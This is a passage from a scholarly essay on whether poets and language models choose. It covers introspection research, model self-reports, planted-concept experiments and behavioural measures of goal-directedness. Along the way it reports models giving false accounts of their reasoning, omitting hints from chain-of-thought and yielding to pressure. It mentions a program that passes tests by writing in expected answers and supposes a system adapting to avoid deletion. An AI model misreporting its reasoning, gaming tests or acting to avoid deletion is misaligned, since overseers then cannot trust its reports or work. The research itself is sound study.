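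Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replies that the number of choices is the wrong measure. French critics once mocked the Impressionists because their paintings seemed to take too little effort. Wong agrees with Chiang that AI programs lack intention, and he doesn't regard them as artists, only as tools that human artists can use. The photographer Phillip Toledano, whom Boucher quotes, says that making a picture with AI takes more conscious thought than taking a photograph, because he has to decide on the weather, the lens and everyone's expression.

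Tim Boucher, an artist and writer, objects that art doesn't feel like choosing. When his writing or painting is going well, his sense of making choices seems "switched off, or almost muted". He associates choosing with shopping on Amazon, where he has to compare star ratings and wonder whether the reviewers are real. According to *Cultures of Creativity*, an observer similarly said that Poincaré seemed to be led by his work and had no impression of any wilful effort.

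Chiang's claim that artists make ten thousand choices doesn't require the choices to be conscious, so Boucher's experience would refute it only if a person had to notice a choice in order to make it. Boucher also mentions "a lot of looking", and somebody who looks at a painting and then adds to it is probably responding to what seems right or wrong with it. But a camera also responds to light, so his account shows only that he might be evaluating alternatives without feeling that he is.

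### Artists who use chance

Some artists have deliberately left some of their choices to chance. Wong mentions a Dada collage whose maker dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they fell. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. John Cage composed *Music of Changes* (1951) by tossing coins and looking up the results in charts he had prepared of sounds, durations and volumes.

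Cage chose the charts and the method, and he chose to accept the results of the coin tosses, but he didn't choose the particular notes. If art requires the artist to choose each small detail, *Music of Changes* has a poor claim to be art. Chiang could answer that Cage made thousands of choices in preparing the charts. But then choices about the method count, and a person who designs an elaborate way of using a language model might also be making art.

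When the novelist Philip K. Dick had to decide what would happen next in *The Man in the High Castle*, he threw coins and consulted the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. Chiang accepts this because the coins only prompted Dick, who still had to write the sentences himself. Dick could presumably also have ignored an answer that would have ruined the book. An artist who can refuse a random result still chooses whether to keep it, while one who has promised to accept every result made all the choices beforehand.

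### The poet and the model

Suppose "rabbit" came to the poet as suddenly as Poincaré's idea came to him, and it was still her choice. Then a selection can be a choice even if nobody, including the person who made it, can read its steps. In that case, we can't deny that the language model chose "rabbit" merely because nobody can read its steps. But hidden steps don't show that the model chose it, since the decay of a radioactive atom is hidden too and isn't a choice.

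We know what a human mind is like from the inside, which gives us some reason to think the poet chose her words even when we can't see how. Her brain resembles other people's, and people often choose by comparing alternatives in ways they can report. This argument from similarity works best for slow, deliberate choices and gives much less support when a word simply came to her.

A. E. Housman said in a 1933 lecture that two stanzas of one of his poems came into his head during a walk. A third came after some coaxing, but he had to compose the fourth himself, which took thirteen attempts over more than a year. The rejected versions of the fourth stanza are good evidence that he was comparing each attempt with some standard. He didn't say which stanzas had come to him on the walk, and readers can't easily tell from the poem.

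Software could leave the same evidence. A program could have a language model write a hundred couplets, score them and keep one, and its records would be more complete than any poet's notebooks. If somebody else had written the scoring rule, the records would show that the whole system selected by that rule, but we could learn little from them about how the model produced each couplet. A model that drafts several lines and then criticises them itself would be a closer match for Housman.

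Revising for a reason is stronger evidence of agency than rejecting drafts, because a random process can also discard things. If the poet replaces "habit" because it sounds dull, she should also avoid dull words elsewhere, though she might bring "habit" back for a poem about monks, where it can also mean a robe. A model can revise a line and give a reason too, but the reasons people and models give don't always match what produced the change. An observer can check whether the revisions follow the stated reason across many poems. Models could pass this check, and some probably would when given simple instructions, such as to write for young children.

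A poet may pursue an aim for years. Poincaré's sudden ideas came only after days of effort on problems he had set himself, and he recognised their value because he had been looking for them. A language model that writes a couplet and stops has no such history. But a software agent can keep notes, return to a project and discard work that doesn't serve it, and could in principle do so for years. We could tell from its records that the aim had lasted, but not whose aim it was.

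A stake in the result is the hardest of these to find in software. A bad poem can embarrass a poet, and a good one can please her for the rest of her life. Engineers could build a system whose future depended on its poems, for example by deleting it if readers disliked them, and check whether it changed its writing to avoid deletion. But it might do so without minding being deleted, so the test wouldn't show that it had a stake.

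A choice in the modest sense doesn't require a stake in the outcome. People choose between two identical-looking chairs in a waiting room without caring which they get. A stake matters more for Chiang's question of whether a poem expresses anything, and perhaps for Velleman's question of whether a person fully takes part in her own action.

This evidence supports the claim that the poet can make choices, but not that she chose this particular word. Even after years of drafts and ambitions, she could have written "rabbit" because she remembered it from a book. She could still have crossed it out, though. If she reread the line, considered "habit" and kept "rabbit", she chose to keep the word, wherever it came from.

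A model that writes one line and stops can't go back and change a word. If it chose "rabbit", it must have done so before the program added the word to the text.

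## What a chooser's own account of its choice is worth

An observer can ask the poet why she kept "rabbit", and can ask a language model why it chose the same word. Both will probably give a sensible reason, such as that a rabbit suits a line about a carrot. Psychologists have spent nearly fifty years comparing such reasons with what actually caused people's choices, and researchers now do the same with language models.

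### Reasons that sound right

In their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everybody denied it.

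Another of their experiments is closer to finding a rhyme. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such tests, learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected word from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recite them. A poet might say that she chose "rabbit" because of the carrot, when the word came from something she had read that morning.

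When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some words, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected, and for others nobody reported one. The students seem to have been guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within about 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched a weight twirl on a cord, which helped no one. These people all credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

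These people were wrong about what had influenced them, but they may still have chosen. Maier's subjects used a pendulum because they could see that it would bring the cords together. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment fail to identify what we should expect introspection to reveal. A shopper might, for instance, be right that the last pair felt finest to her without knowing that its position had made it feel that way.

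Nisbett and Wilson proposed comparing people's explanations of their own behaviour with those of outsiders. If people have special access to the causes of their behaviour, they should explain it better than someone who has only heard the situation described. Latané and Darley's bystander studies suggest they often don't. The more people overheard what sounded like a seizure, the less likely any one of them was to help. The participants insisted the presence of others hadn't affected them, and people who had only heard about the experiments predicted it would make no difference. Both groups were probably relying on the same common beliefs about helping.

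Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were generally no better than the participants' reports.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Comparisons between participants and outsiders soon proved problematic. Johansson, Hall and colleagues explain in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006) that too many things besides introspection affect how accurate each group is. Most of that team had already tried a different method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005).

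In that experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%), and no more than 26% even counting those they reported afterwards. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect the researchers call choice blindness.

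Independent raters found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the substituted face had. If they believed what they said, they were confabulating, which means sincerely giving reasons that don't match what produced the choice. Other explanations fitted only the original face. For example, one person praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Some people evidently kept a trace of their real reasons.

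The 2006 study repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. It compared the words in 228 explanations of real choices with those in 163 explanations of swapped ones and found very few differences. Someone reading only a transcript would therefore struggle to tell a true account from a false one.

Later detection rates vary a good deal:

- In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones.
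- In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of changes to their own ratings.
- In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% of swaps at once, while children choosing toys noticed half or more.
- In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 online participants who compared pairs of AI-written replies missed 91% of swaps.

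People may also notice a swap and not mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials. Participants reported a little over half of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them which pairs had been swapped. With colour photographs, participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't reported, but with black-and-white faces they identified only 20 of 68. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when they didn't report the swap.

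Ten people in the photograph experiment never reported a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. These eight knew they hadn't chosen that picture, so they weren't confabulating. The finding may apply less to the original card trick, since people who see a photograph passed straight across the table have little reason to suspect a swap. Others may have changed their minds when they saw the second face, in which case their reasons were real but formed after the original choice.

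### Asking how instead of why

Better questions can improve people's accounts. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students. On some swapped trials, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it. On others, the photograph stayed face down during an interview of 17 to 45 minutes.

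The interviewer helped the student return to the moment of choosing, hear the question again and see the two faces. She then asked what the student had looked at first, what had happened next, and how it had become clear that the decision was made. She never asked "why". The student turned over the photograph only after answering these questions.

| | Swaps | Noticed at once | Noticed at any stage |
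|---|---|---|---|
| Guided interview | 25 | 8 (32%) | 20 (80%) |
| Ordinary question | 48 | 5 (10%) | 16 (33%) |

The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped, though the researchers checked that she hadn't suggested anything about the faces. Thinking about a face for half an hour might also just make it easier to remember.

Someone who notices that she is holding the wrong photograph remembers which face she chose, but she may not know how she chose it. One student said she had kept the first face in mind and laid it over the second like a tracing. Her account may be accurate, but the experiment didn't check it against independent evidence of what she had done.

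*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes a way to make this comparison. Researchers would choose a mental process that they can measure but people can't report accurately, direct people's attention to it, and see whether their reports came to match the measurements. With the stockings, for example, they could coach shoppers to notice how their impressions changed from one pair to the next. If the coaching worked, the shoppers most influenced by position should then be the ones who reported that influence.

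### Whether awareness comes too late

People might misreport their choices because they become aware of them only afterwards. In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked, and to note where a spot moving round a clock face was when they first felt the urge. A slow build-up of brain activity, the readiness potential, began roughly half a second before the movement, but people reported the urge only about a fifth of a second before it. Many readers concluded that the brain had chosen before the person knew.

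Aaron Schurger and his colleagues offered another interpretation in 2012. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, they may move when the drift happens to cross a threshold. To find the readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them. This selects stretches in which activity had just drifted upwards, so the average looks like a steady build-up. On this view, the early activity is random drift rather than a decision already made, and the selection may come much closer to the moment when people report the urge.

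Even if Libet's critics are wrong, a late report can be accurate, just as a witness can correctly describe an accident that is already over. If awareness follows selection, it is not what did the selecting, but the brain might still have compared the alternatives beforehand. (Libet's subjects had very little to compare, because it made no difference when they moved.)

### What models write about their answers

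When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in school. That account was false, although the model had computed the answer. Someone who had seen only the sum would have guessed the same method, so asking Claude gave no further information about how it got the answer.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning could help produce the answer. Anthropic found cases where it did and cases where it probably didn't. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal activity, which represented the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there.

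Researchers can also check written reasoning without looking inside a model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the answers. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The question without the hint served as a control, so the researchers could compare each model with itself, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different groups of students.

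A model can sometimes make this comparison for itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models could each consult a copy of themselves that hadn't seen details of race and gender. They mostly adopted the copy's answer, which brought their decisions closer to those of a truly blinded model than any other method in the study did. This is more reliable than asking a model whether race affected its decision, but the model learns what it would have decided by running an experiment, not by introspection. A person can't run the same experiment on herself once she has read a job applicant's name.

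### Choices a model did not make

Wu also tested choice blindness in fifteen language models. Each model picked which of two replies it thought was better and explained why. The next message thanked it for preferring the reply it had rejected and asked what made that one stronger. A control used the same wording but named the reply the model had picked.

Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. People accepted it far more often, but they no longer had the face or reply they had chosen, while the models' earlier answers were still in their context. When the earlier answer was a letter without an explanation, acceptance rose significantly in only four models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models corrected the mistake almost every time in both versions, but they could do so by rereading the letter, as anyone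 else could.

Pressure had a much stronger effect. When a message correctly named the model's choice but called the other reply much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time, even though it could evidently find its earlier choice.

Models are also more likely to keep an answer that appears to be their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model changed its first answer less often when it could see that answer. When the answer was attributed to another model, seeing it made no significant difference. The model then switched answers 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

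In some cases there may have been no choice to report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a game in which a model has to make a secret choice. When the text available to the model specified the choice, the model gave the specified item about 99.9% of the probability when asked for its choice, and in a separate test two models recovered the specified choice in all 160 cases. When nothing had established a choice, the models' answers drifted. A model that claims to have something in mind may therefore have nothing in mind, even though it can reliably keep a secret it has been given.

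The researchers also selected an item by the usual random draw and added it to the text. The model then preferred that item in about 99% of continuations, and its explanations supported whichever item had been drawn. When the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model gave that reason. So it could report a reason that was in the text, but it also produced reasons for an item after the draw had selected it.

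### Planted concepts and trained preferences

Researchers can test whether a model can report on its own internal state by changing that state and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on ordinary text. They used the difference as a pattern for "all caps". They told the model that they might plant thoughts in it, added the pattern to its activity in only some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

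Models sometimes detected and named the planted concept. They could do so before it had affected anything they had written, so they weren't just inferring it from their own text. Wu reports a success rate of about 20% for the best models. According to the study, anything else a model says about the experience may still be confabulated.

A model that always reported a planted thought would detect every one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore measures three rates:

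| Rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection | How often the model reports something unusual when a concept is present |
| False positives | How often it reports something unusual when no concept is present |
| Introspection | How often it both reports and correctly names a concept that is present |

Detection counts as introspective awareness only if it occurs more often than false positives. The results depended heavily on the concept. Of 500 concepts, 242 counted as successes, with detection rates of at least 32%, and 258 counted as failures.

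A model may also fail to report something it has detected internally. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had planted a concept, even though its internal activity contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in its final layers. After it read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. It was still not very good at saying which of nine concepts was present. Its answers carried about 1.05 bits of information, and identifying the right concept every time would take 3.2 bits if all nine were equally likely. A model's denial is thus weak evidence that there is nothing to report, just as people's silence about a swapped photograph is weak evidence that they didn't notice the swap.

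A model that notices a planted concept may still not know why it chose something. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) tested this knowledge more directly by training models to make decisions, such as choosing between flats, with randomly assigned weights for attributes like light and quiet. The models could then report fairly accurately how much weight they gave each attribute. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't get them right by repeating what people usually say about flats. Training the models to explain their decisions improved these reports, including those about decisions they had not been specially trained to make.

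### When a report counts as evidence

Maier's subjects chose the pendulum but misreported what had led them to it, so a false account doesn't show that no choice was made. A fluent account doesn't establish a choice either, since a language model connected to a die could supply a plausible reason for whatever number came up.

A stated reason, however, implies a prediction about what the chooser would do if circumstances changed. A shopper who says she picked a pair of stockings for its weave implies that she would still pick that pair if it were on the left. An outsider who knows about the effect of position would predict that she would pick whichever pair was on the right. If the interviewer rearranges the stockings and the outsider is right more often, the shopper's report has added nothing. A report counts as evidence when it predicts the effect of an intervention better than an outsider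 with the same data could.

By this standard, even a true report can be uninformative. Suppose the poet and the model both say they chose "rabbit" because of the carrot. This implies that they would probably have chosen "habit" if the first line had been about a monk, but anyone who read the couplet could have predicted that. The poet would tell us more if she said she favours words with a double "b". An editor could test this by offering her pairs of rhymes that fit equally well. If her stated preference predicted 80 choices out of 100 and an outsider who had read her published poems predicted 78, her report would add very little. If the outsider predicted only 55, she would know something about her choices that the outsider didn't.

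Felix Binder and colleagues applied a similar standard to language models in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second to predict the first model's answers from a record of them. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, and stayed accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. This worked only on simple tasks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) extends the comparison and tests whether a model can learn to explain its own internal workings better than methods that rely on other models. Plunkett's models need the same kind of comparison, because an outsider who had watched enough choices between flats could also estimate the weights.

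The phrase "with the same data" matters because an engineer with a complete copy of a model can change its circumstances, run it and see what it does, which is at least as good as any report. The model's report might be true and still add nothing to what the engineer knows. Nobody can copy a poet, so her account is more useful, even if it is no more accurate.

Stating a reason can also change later behaviour, since the system may then act consistently with it. A poet who has just said she loves double "b"s can't forget saying so, but with a language model, an experimenter can store the report elsewhere, remove it from the text and run the altered case from the beginning.

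A report that meets the standard may still describe something other than a choice. A thermostat might have a display that shows the room's temperature and the setting. Someone who reads both numbers can predict the effect of turning the setting down more accurately than someone who can't see them. The display is accurate, but the mechanism it describes compares temperatures, not outcomes. The poet's report would be better evidence of choice if it correctly identified an alternative she had considered and her reason for rejecting it.

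## Tests from behaviour: is an agent or a mechanism the better explanation?

An observer who doesn't trust the poet's or the model's account of "rabbit" can instead study what each has written over time. Several researchers have proposed tests that need only a record of a system's behaviour and circumstances. Most build on Dennett's idea that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, and they quantify how well.

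### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. It describes an agent by the goal it pursues, and a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs. An observer can describe anything either way, but one description is often much better. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally good, since the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". For the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would have to list all the weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

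The calculation has four steps:

1. List the mechanical rules that the system might be following, and give each one a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Work out how probable the recorded behaviour would be under each rule, and average these probabilities using the weights. Call the result D.
3. Do the same for the goals that the system might be pursuing, allowing for some mistakes. Call the result A.
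4. Calculate the probability that the system is an agent. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, this is A ÷ (A + D).

The averaging matters because, for any record, a long enough list of rules will contain one that fits it perfectly. That rule adds little to D if it is one of trillions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square in front of it. These combine in 24 ways, and it can move in four directions, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. As an agent, it has one of four possible goals, one for reaching each balloon. The table gives the negative natural logarithms of D and A, so a lower number means a better fit.

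| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | nearly 0 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | 83.53 | 72.04 | nearly 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the two figures differ by 6.85, so the triangle's path is about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable if the triangle was an agent. With even starting odds, the probability that it was an agent is 940 ÷ 941, or 0.999. For an observer who had thought beforehand that only one system in a thousand was an agent, the probability would be slightly below one half. The starting odds matter less as the record gets longer.

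The random walk fits both descriptions badly. It counts as a device only because that description fits slightly better and the calculation has no third option.

The result also depends on which goals the tester includes. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description fitted this path much worse than the device description (92.14 against 64.49). When the researchers allowed the goal to change, the agent figure fell to 30.30 and the test classified the triangle as an agent. A tester could explain any wandering as a long series of goals, but the method assigns a low probability to each change of goal, so an explanation with many changes scores badly.

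An experimenter can steer the triangle through any sequence of moves, so a high probability of agency is not evidence of what is inside the triangle. The result could still be correct for the whole system, which included an experimenter with a goal. But the test can't identify which part of the system had the goal, just as a record of couplets looks the same whether a model wrote them or a person typed them in.

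The list of rules has a deeper problem. Orseau and colleagues would ideally include every rule that a computer could follow, with more weight for shorter programs, but one of those programs could work out the best path to a balloon and then follow it. A tester could then describe any agent as a device by including the planning program. The penalty for that program's length is fixed, so the odds in favour of agency could never rise above a certain limit, however long the record. The researchers suggest also penalising programs for their running time. Since agents would not be penalised for the time they spend planning, too many things might then look like agents, so the researchers suggest a further penalty for complicated goals. These changes are reasonable, but they make the verdict depend partly on the choice of penalties.

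The distinction between device and agent is awkward because a system can be both. The route planner's code is a mechanical rule for comparing routes and returning the quickest. The calculation can also favour agency when a system compares no options. AlphaGo's network can play well without searching ahead, and even Block's machine of stored answers would probably count as an agent that wants to talk like Aunt Bertha. The test identifies systems whose behaviour is easier to predict if we assume a goal, and some of these may not make choices.

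### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. This measure, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, does not use mechanical rules.

A goal alone doesn't give a probability for each decision, because the system might be good or bad at pursuing it. So the researchers consider every level of competence. For each level, they assume that the system behaves as randomly as it can while still doing that well, which avoids adding assumptions about how it goes about it. ("Entropy" here is a measure of randomness.) They then use the level that predicts the system best. For one decision with n options, the formulas are:

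probability of an option = e^(β × its value) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × value) over all options)

goal-directedness = the highest average, over all values of β, of ln(probability of the option taken) − ln(1/n)

The first formula is the softmax that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with β in place of 1 ÷ T. When β is 0, every option is equally likely. A large positive β makes the best option almost certain, and a large negative β does the same for the worst. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms.

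Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, and that the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the average logarithm is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats, where a nat is a unit of information and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 of them. Other mice score as follows:

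| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | Score | Score with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50%, like a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Never | −∞ | 0.69 | −0.69 |

A mouse that never finds the cheese scores as high as one that always does, because an observer who knows where the cheese is can predict both perfectly. The equal scores make sense because a mouse that missed the cheese a hundred times in a row would almost certainly be avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can multiply the score by −1 whenever a system does worse than chance. The sign helps test whether a system serves a particular goal, but it isn't needed to test whether the system responds to the outcome at all.

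Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. The highest possible score depends on the number of decisions and options, so one perfect choice between two options scores at most 0.69, while ten score at most 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as an amount of evidence. A system with very few possible actions, such as a thermostat with one switch, has to make many decisions before its record provides much evidence.

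They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner, and its goal is the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top edge between the two corners, and wind sometimes blows the system an extra square up. In one experiment, the system followed the best policy but made some of its moves at random. Its score for the real goal fell from 2.4 when a tenth of its moves were random to 0.20 when half were, and almost to zero when nearly all were.

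In the other experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and used the best policy each time:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real goal | Score for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They explain that many policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. (The slight rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this pattern.)

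For the last column, the program was not given the goal and searched for the one that best predicted the behaviour. The search can miss the best goal, which is presumably why the one it found scored lower than the real goal in the first row. When the real goal was larger, the one it found scored much higher, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal made up of only those squares predicted the behaviour better than the goal that had produced it.

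### Goals that fit by accident

A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if the cheese is on each side half the time. But if the cheese is on the left in every recorded trial, the mouse scores 0.69, the same as one that is looking for cheese. They acknowledge that the measure covers only the recorded circumstances, and suggest that changing those circumstances might separate real goals from spurious ones.

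A tester can also make almost any behaviour look goal-directed by choosing the goal afterwards. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly that. The researchers therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. Saying that Claude wanted to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" predicts the line perfectly but doesn't explain why Claude wrote it. A tester would do better to test for a broader goal, such as rhyming, over many couplets.

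But the result depends on what the tester thought to measure. A poet trying to avoid the letter "e" might score close to zero for rhyme, and a tester who had never considered that letter would see no goal. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goals.

Even a high score may not show whether a system pursues an outcome as an end or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's. For example, a model that rhymes in order to please its readers would look as though rhyming were its goal.

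The comparison with random guessing is also easy to pass. A thermostat that always switches the heating the right way gets a perfect score for keeping the room warm, though Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case. To show that a system is more than a device, we have to show that a goal predicts its behaviour better than a simple mechanical rule does.

### Measurements on language models

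A language model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several to get a good estimate. The researchers also asked each model just to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors there to simulate how tall a tower it could build if it measured as carefully as it was able to. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's own 17 cm, the score would be 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. (These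 heights are invented.)

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and built its towers without doing so. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. They ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, so we can learn little about current models from their scores.

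The score measures effort towards a goal someone else has set. A route planner that always returns the quickest route scores 1, so a high score can't show that a system has goals of its own. A system with a low score may still have them. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity. Persistence can also mislead, since some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept measuring the same block.

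*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, could find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as favouring moves to the right.

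When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. On other grids, two paths were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

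These results might mean that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. Or it might have learned from descriptions of games that people usually pick keys up, and followed the pattern without expecting anything from it. It might also have misunderstood the task. Its moves are consistent with all three explanations. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough for two further reasons. A system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with different goals may behave well for as long as doing so serves those goals.

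### Methods from behavioural science

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, think that researchers could learn much more from behaviour if they stopped looking mainly at success. They give the example of two programs that both change faulty code so that it passes all its tests. One repairs the underlying fault, while the other just writes in the answers that the tests expect.

They let M be the usual score and φ a property the observer cares about, such as a system's strategy. If two systems can have the same M but different φ, then M doesn't identify φ. A good behavioural test adds a measurement B, based on the sequence of actions, that differs whenever φ does. For the two programs, B might be how much of the code each one changed and how general the changes were.

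Cherep and colleagues want AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists and biologists, who have long studied subjects that can't explain themselves. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers altered the prices, ratings and other details on a shopping website and watched what AI agents bought. The agents responded much more strongly to each change than human shoppers did, which a count of successful purchases wouldn't have shown.

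Cherep and colleagues also recall the psychologist Morgan's principle, from the early study of animals, that one shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what it did. Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal odds at the start, whereas Morgan's principle would give the device higher odds. Favouring the device seems wise for systems that have learned from human writing, because they can easily produce behaviour that looks human. But the primatologist Frans de Waal, whom Cherep and colleagues also cite, warned against the opposite mistake of treating a failure to detect an ability as proof that the animal lacks it.

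For the couplet, φ might be whether a model settles on its rhyme before it begins the line. A model that settles later should sometimes reach the end of a line with no natural rhyme available, so an observer could count forced rhymes over thousands of couplets. However, if the late-settling model were skilful enough to end every line with a natural rhyme, B would be the same for it as for a model that settles early, even though φ differed.

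### A necessary condition for agency

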